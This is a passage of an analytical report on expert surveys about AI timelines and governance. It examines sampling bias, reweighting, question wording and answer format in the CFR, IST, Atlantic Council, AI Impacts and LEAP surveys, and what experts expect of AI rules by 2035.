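CFR's age figures are somewhat reassuring about the missing profiles. Among the 224 people in the three main age groups, 46 percent expected frontier AI capability to be concentrated, the same share as in the full sample, so those who left their age blank must have split in roughly the same way. This check covers only the capability question, and nobody can repeat it for policy questions that the people with missing profiles never answered.

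### Who answered

| | CFR | IST | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 362, of whom 232 gave a profile | 111 | 447 |
| Geography | 84% based in North America, 5% in Europe, 3% in East Asia and the Pacific | All based in the United States | Citizens of 72 countries; 52% from the United States |
| Age or experience | 41% aged 65 or over; 28% aged 50–64 | Median of ten years in government among those who have served | About three-quarters over 50 |
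| Work | 43% in business, including 10% in AI labs or infrastructure; 22% in academia or research; 12% in national government | 87% with US government service, most often in the Defense Department | Business, non-profits, government, universities, consultancies and international bodies |

Men made up 68 percent of CFR's respondents and about three-quarters of the Atlantic Council's. The largest professional field among CFR's respondents was international relations or security studies, at 28 percent, but AI or computer science research came second, at 17 percent.

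Surveys can define a respondent's country differently. CFR asked where people were based and the Atlantic Council asked for citizenship, so a Nigerian professor working in Washington would count as North American in the first survey and Nigerian in the second.

### Reweighting CFR's result by age

Younger respondents to the CFR survey were much more likely to expect concentration. The table compares the actual mix of ages with a hypothetical one that has fewer older respondents.

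| Age group | Respondents | Expect concentration | Actual share of the three groups | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% | 29% | 42.5% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% | 29% | 42.5% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% | 42% | 15% |

To find the overall result, multiply each group's percentage by its share and add the products:

- **Actual mix:** (65 × 61 + 64 × 53 + 95 × 32) ÷ 224 ≈ 46 percent
- **Invented mix:** 0.425 × 61 + 0.425 × 53 + 0.15 × 32 ≈ 53 percent

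In the hypothetical age mix, each respondent aged 65 or over counts as about a third of a respondent, and each younger one counts as about one and a half. This weighting alone turns a narrow majority for diffusion into a narrow majority for concentration.

If the two younger groups stay equal in size, CFR's headline majority reverses once people aged 65 or over make up less than 28 percent of the sample, well before their share falls to 15 percent. The two younger groups average 57 percent, so the overall figure is 57 − 25*s*, where *s* is the oldest group's share. That equals 50 when *s* is 0.28.

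Pollsters routinely reweight their samples to match census figures, such as the share of adults over 65. There is no census of foreign-policy experts, and the 15 percent above is not an authoritative target. CFR could reweight its results to match its own membership, which would at least produce an estimate for a definite group.

Even with a good target, reweighting only corrects for characteristics that the organisers recorded. It assumes that the 65 respondents aged 35–49 think like the people of that age who didn't reply. If those who replied are unusually worried about a few companies dominating AI, giving them more weight makes the error worse. Reweighting also can't make up for having too few people in a group. Only two or three respondents were under 35, and multiplying their answers by ten would treat a couple of personal opinions as the views of their whole age group.

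The figures also don't show that age itself causes the difference. Younger respondents may be more likely to work in technology or to use AI every day, which could explain the difference instead. An analyst would need to compare people of different ages within the same profession to separate these effects, and with 224 people many of those groups would be tiny.

### Why a margin of error doesn't help

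The standard formula for a margin of error doesn't apply to CFR's survey, because respondents decided for themselves whether to answer. The formula requires a defined population and a known chance of selection for each person in it. If a pollster drew 362 people at random from a large population and found 54 percent in favour of something, the margin of error would be about 5 points. This means that if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within 5 points of the true value.

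Quoting the margin anyway would mislead readers, because it omits the larger source of error. The change in age mix above moved the result by 7 points, more than the calculated margin. Having ten times as many respondents would cut that margin to less than 2 points but would not reduce the age problem.

It is more informative to report results for each major group and show how much the total changes under several reasonable mixes of those groups. If a finding holds under all of them, readers can worry less about who happened to answer. Some reasonable changes to the age mix alone are enough to eliminate the capability majority.

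### How geography changes the answers

The Atlantic Council's survey gives the clearest evidence that answers differ by where respondents come from. Among respondents from the Global South (a loose term for countries outside the wealthiest group), 76 percent expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, compared with 54 percent of everyone else. Aylward and colleagues also found that only 60 percent of the Global South group expected the United States to remain the dominant military power, compared with 76 percent of the others.

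Only 18 percent of the respondents came from the Global South, which kept the overall figure for China's economy at 58 percent. If half had come from there, with the same views, that majority would have grown to 65 percent.

About 80 respondents came from the Global South, 54 percent of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. The citizenship table in the Atlantic Council report lists 11 respondents from Colombia, four from India and one from China, although India and China together have more than a third of the world's population. Giving the Global South more weight would therefore mostly add weight to the opinions of Latin American strategists, who may see China quite differently from Indian strategists.

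CFR's survey doesn't allow even this rough comparison. Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean each accounted for less than 1 percent of respondents who gave a location, or two people at most. In one of its policy questions, CFR asked how new development paths for the Global South would arise, so the answers are mainly North American opinions about countries elsewhere.

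### The case for and against asking elites

These groups are unrepresentative, but most members of the public have never had a reason to think about how many organisations can train a frontier model, and many would guess if polled. Elites also tend to answer carefully once they agree to take part. Vis and Stolwijk cite earlier research that found they skip fewer questions than the general public, although CFR's drop-out shows that this can't be taken for granted.

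The stronger argument, and IST's reason for its survey, is that elites' beliefs influence events even when those beliefs are wrong. *Studying Leaders and Elites* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2020) reviews research on how leaders' backgrounds affect their behaviour in office. If the people who draft policy think an AI treaty is impossible, they are unlikely to spend much effort negotiating one, and their pessimism may help bring about the outcome they expect.

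Most of the experts in the Atlantic Council's survey expected China's economy to overtake that of the United States by 2036, a belief that may be both influential and wrong. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on international economics at the Council, responded that the experts were "very likely wrong". They calculated that if 2025 growth rates continued, China would overtake the United States in 2041, five years after the survey's horizon. An official who accepts the majority view might still act on it by making concessions to Beijing or rushing to restrict its access to technology.

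This argument fits some samples better than others. IST's respondents include former under secretaries, retired generals and people now serving in government, so their beliefs plausibly affect US policy. Only 12 percent of the CFR respondents who gave a profile work in national government. Others may advise officials or influence them through companies and the press, but the survey didn't measure that. Many of the 41 percent who are 65 or over will have retired by 2035, when younger people will be making the decisions.

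Elites in one country also cannot stand in for elites elsewhere. An effective international agreement on frontier AI would need officials in both Beijing and Washington, but these surveys include almost no views from Chinese officials. An organiser who wants to justify an elite sample by its influence should first list the governments and companies whose decisions matter most, then set a minimum number of respondents for each. CFR has partner institutes around the world through the Council of Councils. It could ask each to recruit, say, fifteen specialists in its own country, then report the results by country before combining them.

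## How much wording can change an expert's answer

Even an ideal group of specialists might give different answers if the organiser worded a question differently. The most reliable way to measure this effect is a randomised test, in which the organiser randomly divides respondents into groups and gives each group a different version of the question. The groups should be similar on average in age, profession and outlook, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause.

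AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, tested the effect of wording in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers by asking some questions in more than one version. The forecasts are now out of date, but the differences between the answers to each version still show how strongly wording can affect experts' answers.

### Every task or every occupation

For the first wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Most were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked the same question about every *occupation*.

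Each person gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by a later one. The researchers drew a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. That year was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations.

This result is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet both later waves showed the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers from six leading conferences and journals in 2023. Of these, 1,714 answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.

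| Wave | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and the two versions differed in more than one word. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to choose a later date. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what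 was feasible.

The 2016 figures suggest that thinking about a specific job does affect forecasts. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America gave even odds that machines would do every task within 74 years, but for the job of AI researcher, the figure was about 124 years. The first forecast already covered every task an AI researcher performs, and these respondents know exactly what those tasks are.

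The 69-year difference therefore reflects the combined effect of a new word, a missing assumption and several warm-up questions. To find out which matters most, a survey organiser has to change them one at a time.

### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the answer format. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half were given dates and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the given probabilities were 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the given dates were usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

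People who were given a probability and asked for a year expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability expected it in 34. Counting from 2023, those dates are roughly 2040 and 2057. The two formats should give the same result. An expert who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2040 should answer "2040" when asked when the chance will reach 50 percent, and "50 percent" when asked how likely the event is by 2040.

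The 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when the combined forecast moved 13 years closer after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An organiser who switched formats between two waves could therefore create an apparent shift in expert opinion larger than the real one. AI Impacts could rule this out because it kept both formats in every wave. Even the group with the later forecast gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

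Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally. Most other organisers can't do this because they use only one format. IST asked its respondents to give years for fixed probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates among AI researchers. National-security officials may react differently, but this choice could partly explain IST's early dates for human-level AI.

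### Percentages or odds

A question's format can matter far more when the event is a rare disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their median answer was 5 percent.

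In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten reference odds, then asked them to answer by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The reference odds included the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for human extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 1 in 20. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

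A follow-up survey is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because opinions can change between the two surveys. But no ordinary change of opinion would explain a factor of 750,000. The harder problem is telling what caused the drop, because the institute introduced the odds format and the examples together. Odds make tiny numbers easy to write, whereas few people would think of typing 0.0000067 percent, which is about 1 in 15 million. The examples also included some very rare events, which may have pulled the answers down. A test could separate the two causes by using four groups, with two answering in percentages and two in odds, and only one of each pair seeing the examples.

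It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. One member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because the specialists had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the odds format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a 3 percent risk would become 0.03 percent.

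The same doubt applies to one of IST's most striking results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had respondents choose a percentage range for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and another for the highest chance that society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both, 61 percent chose a range for the risk at least as high as the one for their limit. This includes 16 percent who chose the same range for both, some of whom may have had a risk slightly below their limit in mind. The other 45 percent chose a higher range for the risk. The 61 and 45 percent shares would both shrink if asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of the risk more than their limits, but IST's data can't show whether it would.

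### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025, critics found a different kind of wording problem in the first report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The panellists had read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

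The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. But the report stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress.

These are different quantities. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the question to an election forecast. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote might have an 80 or 90 percent chance of winning. The pseudonymous forum author titotal then worked through the problem in more detail.

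An example with only two outcomes, rapid and not rapid, shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it doesn't, she still expects 20 percent to choose "rapid", because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she should expect on average is:

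0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent

So she believes the chance is 23 percent but should answer 36. That answer depends on how the institute scores her. The average, 36, is best if the rule penalises the square of her error, as titotal says LEAP's does. If the rule penalises the absolute error, she should answer 20, because she thinks that share is by far the most likely.

The calculation also works in reverse. If she expects *a* percent of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and *b* percent otherwise, then an answer of 23 implies a probability of rapid progress of (23 − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

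| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Expected share otherwise (*b*) | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report was right only if the experts expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if their other expectations happened to cancel out. Someone who answered 23 could think rapid progress is very unlikely or could give it a one-in-three chance.

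Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some respondents may have just given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report's description was correct for their answers. Nobody knows how many did this, so the 23 percent is hard to interpret even with the right label.

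Researchers at the institute defended the question. They said people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. They also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any individual's. One of them, Ezra Karger, said that even a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens could give an informative forecast of what *other* experts will say. He added that the criticism had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence.

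The institute nevertheless corrected the report, which by 2 December 2025 stated that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The defence gives a good reason for asking about votes, but not for asking only about votes. As titotal points out, one expert may forecast a 50 percent vote because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they expect the panel to vote at random. Also asking how likely rapid progress is would distinguish the two, and the institute could still score the question about the panel.

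Bouchard originally complained that the scenarios may have made fast progress seem normal, because even the slow one, the lowest option, included household robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that people could choose "slow" as the best match even if they expected less, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither side could show how much the scenarios affected the answers, because everyone had seen the same three. The author said that LEAP was adding tests of framing, which are the right way to measure that effect.

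### Three surveys and three dates for human-level AI

Readers often have to compare surveys that weren't designed to be compared. Within about eight months, three such surveys produced very different results on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| | Atlantic Council | IST | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities in any task | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost |
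| Form of the answer | Whether it will exist by 2036 | Years for 10, 50 and 90 percent probability | Probability before 2100, then the year if it happens |
| Result | 58% expect it by 2036 | 80% gave a best guess of 2035 or earlier | Median expert date of 2050 |
| Respondents | Strategists from 72 countries | US national-security practitioners | AI experts from several fields |
| Dates | November–December 2025 | April–July 2026 | April–May 2026 |

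The percentages in the first two columns are shares of respondents, so IST's 80 percent doesn't mean that its respondents saw an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2035. LEAP's 2050 is better compared with IST's median best guess of 2032, which is 18 years earlier.

LEAP's date also depends on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 percent. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens, and the median answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. If one person held all these median views, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50, or 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional chance would be 62.5 percent, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Without the condition, the gap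 with IST would therefore be about 25 years.

(This question was an improvement on the one about scenarios. It asked for the probability of a majority verdict instead of a vote share, so the institute could report the answer as a probability.)

The definitions explain some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. IST required only human-level knowledge and intelligence, without specifying which humans or at what cost. LEAP's definition looks harder to meet, which is consistent with its later date.

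The Atlantic Council's definition doesn't fit this pattern. "Any task" allows no exceptions, while LEAP's definition allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Read literally, the Council's milestone could well be harder to reach. But Aylward and colleagues found that a majority expected it by 2036, while the median LEAP expert gave LEAP's milestone only a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming it happens this century. Some respondents may be reacting to the familiar term "AGI" and paying little attention to the definition. Several of IST's respondents distrusted the term itself, and one accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment.

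The respondents also differ, which can matter a lot even when the wording stays the same. On the task question in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected the milestone in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Given that 44-year gap between two groups of machine-learning researchers, the gap of 18 or 25 years between LEAP and IST is much less surprising.

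Different samples sometimes agree, however. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 AI Impacts survey with one in which Toby Walsh had asked an almost identical question. Walsh's median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that machine-learning researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey.

Timing probably explains little of the gap between the IST and LEAP surveys, which overlapped by eleven days. However, IST continued into July, and some of its respondents said they had recently shortened their timelines. The Atlantic Council finished its survey more than four months before either of the others began.

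The surveys differed in definition, answer format and sample, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the remaining gap. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure the definition's effect by giving IST's definition to a random half of the LEAP panel and LEAP's definition to the other half, with the same answer format. If the two halves gave dates 15 years apart, the definition would explain most of the gap, but if the dates were two years apart, the main cause would be something else, probably the sample.

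### A wording test for CFR's governance slider

Neither CFR, IST nor the Atlantic Council appears to have published a randomised wording test of its AI questions. CFR's published questionnaire has only one version of each question. The governance slider would be a good question to test first, because it produced CFR's clearest finding and came early in the survey, before anyone dropped out.

CFR could test two changes at once. The first would swap the ends of the slider, putting "fragmented" on the left and "coherent" on the right. The meaning would stay the same, so any difference in the answers would come from framing alone. The second would remove "with enforcement mechanisms" from the coherent end to test whether respondents notice the change in meaning.

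| | "Coherent" on the left | "Fragmented" on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **With the enforcement phrase** | Group 1: CFR's current version, 91 people | Group 2: 90 people |
| **Without the enforcement phrase** | Group 3: 90 people | Group 4: 91 people |

The survey software would assign each respondent to a group at random, and everyone would still answer one slider question. CFR would measure the effect of direction by converting all the scores to the same scale and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4. It would measure the effect of the enforcement phrase by comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4. Each comparison would use all 362 respondents, 181 on each side.

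If the enforcement phrase matters, removing it should raise the coherence scores, because a world with shared but weakly enforced rules would then be closer to the coherent end. If the scores stay the same, respondents may be reading only the words "coherent" and "fragmented" in the label, in which case the results would not be evidence about enforcement.

The size of the effect CFR could detect depends on the number of people in each group and how widely their answers vary. Brandt and Segal don't report the standard deviation, the usual measure of variation, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The mean coherence score was 32, and slightly more than 80 percent of scores were below 50. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would imply a standard deviation of about 21. The real scores have a longer tail towards coherence, so 22 is a reasonable guess.

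The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is then approximately:

2.8 × 22 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

*n* is the number of people in each group being compared. The 2.8 comes from the common conventions of allowing a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect when there is none and requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

| People on each side | Total | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
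|---|---|---|
| 55 | 110 (about the size of IST's survey) | 12 points |
| 181 | 362 (CFR's survey) | 6.5 points |
| 475 | 950 | 4 points |

With its current number of respondents, CFR could detect a shift of 6.5 points but would often miss one of 4 points, roughly the size of the slider effect that Brucks and Levav found. It would be even less likely to learn whether the two changes reinforce each other, because that would require comparing four groups of about 90 respondents each, and only a difference of around 13 points would show up reliably.

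A result of "no significant difference" would still be useful if CFR reported the range of effects it could rule out. If the means for the two directions differed by 1 point, the 95 percent range would extend about 4.5 points either way, and CFR could say with some confidence that swapping the ends of the scale moves the mean by less than 6 points. The mean of 32 is 18 points from the middle of the scale, so even with an effect of that size, the experts would still expect fragmentation on average.

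The capability slider is more vulnerable, because a shift of just over 4 percentage points would turn the 54 percent majority for diffusion into a minority. A similar test with 362 people could reliably detect only shifts of about 15 percentage points or more. CFR would need roughly 3,100 respondents, more than half of its individual membership, to detect a shift of 5 points.

The three organisations could test the governance slider much more effectively by working together. Their latest surveys had 920 respondents in total, almost enough to detect a 4-point effect. Each organisation would include the same slider and randomly assign its own respondents to the different versions. Strategists, officials and CFR members could still disagree about governance, but that wouldn't distort the test, because each version would go to a similar mix of all three groups.

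## What the experts expect of AI governance by the mid-2030s

Most of CFR's respondents expect the major countries to have separate, competing systems of AI rules in 2035. CFR also asked about treaties, standards and national institutions, but published much less about those answers.

| Subject | What CFR asked | What Brandt and Segal report |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | By 2035, "how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" | More than 80% scored coherence below 50, and 52% below 30; mean 32, median 29 |
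| Domestic institutions | By 2035, how well will regulators, courts and similar bodies "have kept pace with AI capabilities"? | 5% expect them to keep pace |
| Driver of a binding framework | If one "emerges by 2035, which actor or coalition is most likely to have driven it?" | A US-China agreement was the most common choice |
| Standards | "Who is most likely to set de facto global AI standards by 2035?" | Respondents expect competing standards |
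| Binding treaty | How likely is a treaty with verification or enforcement to be in force by 2035? | No result in the text |

About three in ten respondents scored coherence between 30 and 50, and fewer than two in ten scored it 50 or higher. Brandt and Segal add that respondents were humble about their forecasts, so the consensus is broad but tentative.

### The answers on treaties and standards

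CFR asked who would have driven a binding framework if one emerged, so the answers don't show how many respondents expect one. The question was compulsory, so even respondents who thought a framework almost impossible had to name a driver. There were seven options, including "Other", so the top answer could have won with only about 15 percent of the votes. In their text, Brandt and Segal call the result a plurality but give no figure.

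The options also overlap. CFR listed a US-China agreement and a UN-led process as alternatives, but the first can lead to the second. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty the next year. A respondent who expects AI diplomacy to follow the same path could defend either answer.

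On standards, Brandt and Segal write that respondents expect different markets and governments to adopt competing rules on safety, security and transparency. Two of CFR's options fit that description. In one, several powerful states set standards unilaterally, and in the other, no single actor sets them and they "will remain fragmented". Brandt and Segal don't say whether they counted one option or both. The difference matters because a developer might have to follow two sets of rules in the first case and twenty in the second. The word "remain" also implies that standards are already fragmented.

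The treaty question is the most precise in the survey, but Brandt and Segal's text omits the result. Readers can't infer it from the coherence slider. Only a multilateral treaty counts, but neither the United States nor China has to join it. A respondent could score coherence at 20 and still expect a group of European and Asian countries to sign such a treaty. Another might expect Washington and Beijing to inspect each other's data centres under a bilateral deal, which would do far more for coherence but wouldn't count. At least 237 people answered the question, and CFR could publish the share who chose each of the five options in one line.

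### Expecting, judging and wanting

Experts' forecasts for AI governance can differ from both their opinions of current policy and the outcomes they want. One expert might expect separate national rules in 2035, think governments are handling AI sensibly in 2026 and want a global treaty. Another might also expect separate national rules but welcome them, because he fears a world regulator that one great power could control.

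CFR's governance questions are all about what respondents expect for 2035, not what they want. Brandt and Segal's summary presents the results under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", but the survey evidence under that heading consists of forecasts, chiefly the 80 percent who expect fragmentation and the 5 percent who expect domestic institutions to keep up.

The full results contain a similar slip. Brandt and Segal write that only 5 percent of respondents believed domestic institutions "were keeping pace", although CFR had asked about 2035. They say this concern is similar to that of the US public, citing a March 2026 poll in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But the Americans were judging the present, so the two results are less similar than Brandt and Segal suggest.

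There is still a reasonable case for the headline. "Have kept pace" describes the whole period up to 2035, which includes 2026. Respondents can't know what regulators and courts will be like in 2035, so they presumably extrapolated from the ones they know. Institutions also take years to build, so someone who doubts they will be ready in nine years probably has a low opinion of current preparations. One expert in the European Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and still seemed rushed to many people.

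AI governance is already somewhat fragmented. As Kat Duffy writes in CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU's AI Act carries penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global turnover. China has its own rules, including an amended Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI explicitly for the first time and took effect on 1 January 2026.

An expert who forecasts trouble may still think regulators are coping with the AI of 2026, and expect much faster progress to overwhelm them later. CFR also asked for one answer about institutions "in different countries", so a respondent who expected Singapore to cope well and most other countries to cope badly had to average those expectations somehow.

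Nor did the other 95 percent all predict failure. The scale had a middle option, "Neither lagging nor keeping pace", and Brandt and Segal don't give the share who chose it. (The two favourable options were "Mostly keeping pace" and "Broadly keeping pace", which mean nearly the same thing.)

The takeaways end with a stronger claim, that experts are "nearly unanimous that no one is steering". This doesn't match the slider well, because the slider's fragmented end describes every major country operating its own framework. Respondents who chose that end expect plenty of steering, but in different directions.

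CFR could have tested the headline by also asking, on the same five-point scale, how well institutions were keeping pace in 2026. Respondents who answered "Mostly lagging" for both 2026 and 2035 would support it, while those who thought institutions were keeping pace in 2026 but would lag by 2035 would contradict it, despite making equally pessimistic forecasts.

The IST survey provides better evidence of how practitioners judge the current state of AI governance, at least for US national security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to name the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. They most often named speed of response (59 percent), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and industry (38 percent). Almost none of the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons thought the US government was prepared to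 manage AI in nuclear systems.

In the European Delphi, 81 percent thought it likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. But whether governments need to keep up is debatable. One participant objected that regulation expresses a society's values and that new technologies have to conform to them. On this view, a good law against fraud already covers fraud by AI, and lawmakers don't need to respond to every new model. Someone who agrees could expect technology to change much faster than legislation without regarding that as a failure.

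### What experts want

The separate ratings of likelihood and desirability that Ojanen and colleagues collected were often far apart.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Unlikely or very unlikely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| By the end of the decade, multilateral treaties or bodies will provide robust global AI governance | 28% | 37% | 86% |
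| The EU's approach will hinder innovation and drive companies and talent elsewhere | 19% | 46% | 5% |

Only 22 people took part in this round, so the 28 percent who thought robust global governance likely were six people, and the 86 percent who wanted it were 18 of the 21 who rated its desirability. These numbers are too small to compare precisely with CFR's, and the experts answered in mid-2024 about a deadline five years earlier than CFR's. But twelve more people wanted robust governance than thought it likely, which is hard to dismiss in a group of about 22.

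Support for regulation was similar in the second round. Four-fifths of the experts disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, assessments and codes of practice. When asked what would keep European rules useful as the technology changed, they rated sufficient money and staff for enforcement highest, with 84 percent calling it important.

Most of IST's respondents also want international limits, but on a narrower subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Sixty-one percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 17 percent were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "Other", and most of them gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. These answers are good evidence of support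 for negotiations on weapons, but the question did not cover a treaty on civilian frontier AI, the broader kind CFR had in mind.

Their support for specific limits, which IST calls red lines, depended on the use:

- **Nuclear weapons:** 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use them, and 89 percent opposed autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems.
- **Military and cyber operations:** 70 percent would prohibit AI from starting military actions that could escalate between states, and 67 percent would prohibit autonomous cyber operations.
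- **Lethal force:** 56 percent would prohibit autonomous killing without human authorisation.
- **Mass surveillance:** 52 percent would prohibit the use of AI for this purpose.

On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent chose "balanced", 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed, so the majorities above don't mean that the group wants to halt development.

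People who agree that AI needs rules may also disagree about what form the rules should take. Of the 42 people who answered IST's cybersecurity section, 93 percent favoured some regulatory standard for AI risks. But 36 percent preferred federal rules combined with rules for each sector, 31 percent preferred sector rules alone and 26 percent wanted mandatory federal rules across all sectors. If Americans in the same field are this divided over domestic rules, governments that all want a treaty could easily fail to agree on one.

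The nuclear group was more united. Seventy-two percent supported confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as governments telling each other how they use it in their nuclear forces, and 59 percent wanted to use AI to help verify treaties. Only 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone.

IST also asked people to rate their concern about several diplomatic risks from 1 to 5. The lack of international norms for military AI ranked first, with 66 percent concerned. More than a third gave it a 5 ("extremely concerned"), but according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, nobody gave a 5 to any other risk. That would be strange with more than 100 respondents, and the survey software may have displayed or recorded the top of the scale differently for this item. The concern about norms is probably real, but its first place is less certain.

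### More cooperation on technology and a weaker UN

The Atlantic Council's respondents were pessimistic about international institutions. Aylward and colleagues report that 71 percent expected the UN to lose influence over the next decade, while only 6 percent expected it to gain influence. The figures were 65 and 11 percent for the World Trade Organization, and 58 and 9 percent for the UN Security Council. Yet when respondents were asked where international cooperation would increase most, the largest share, 20 percent, chose technology governance, while 19 percent chose climate change and 4 percent chose nuclear non-proliferation.

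These results don't conflict, because a question about the *greatest* increase only ranks the areas. An expert who expects cooperation to grow slightly on technology and shrink on trade, health and arms control will choose technology, and she can also expect the UN to decline. A "no area" option would identify the people who expect no growth anywhere, but it wouldn't change her answer.

Climate diplomacy already has a framework convention, the Paris Agreement and annual summits, while international cooperation on AI has much less in place. One modest AI agreement could therefore be a bigger increase in cooperation than another successful climate summit, even though climate cooperation would still be far more developed.

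Technology governance also ranks first largely because expectations for climate fell sharply. Two years earlier, 49 percent of the Council's respondents had chosen climate change, so technology could have taken the lead without gaining any votes. Its lead of one percentage point is four or five people out of 447. "Technology governance" may also include cybersecurity and biotechnology, so the 20 percent is not a forecast about AI alone.

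The question is also a poor guide to absolute levels of cooperation in other areas. In an earlier edition, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*, less than 2 percent of respondents named nuclear non-proliferation, but the rest didn't necessarily expect the existing nuclear treaties to fail.

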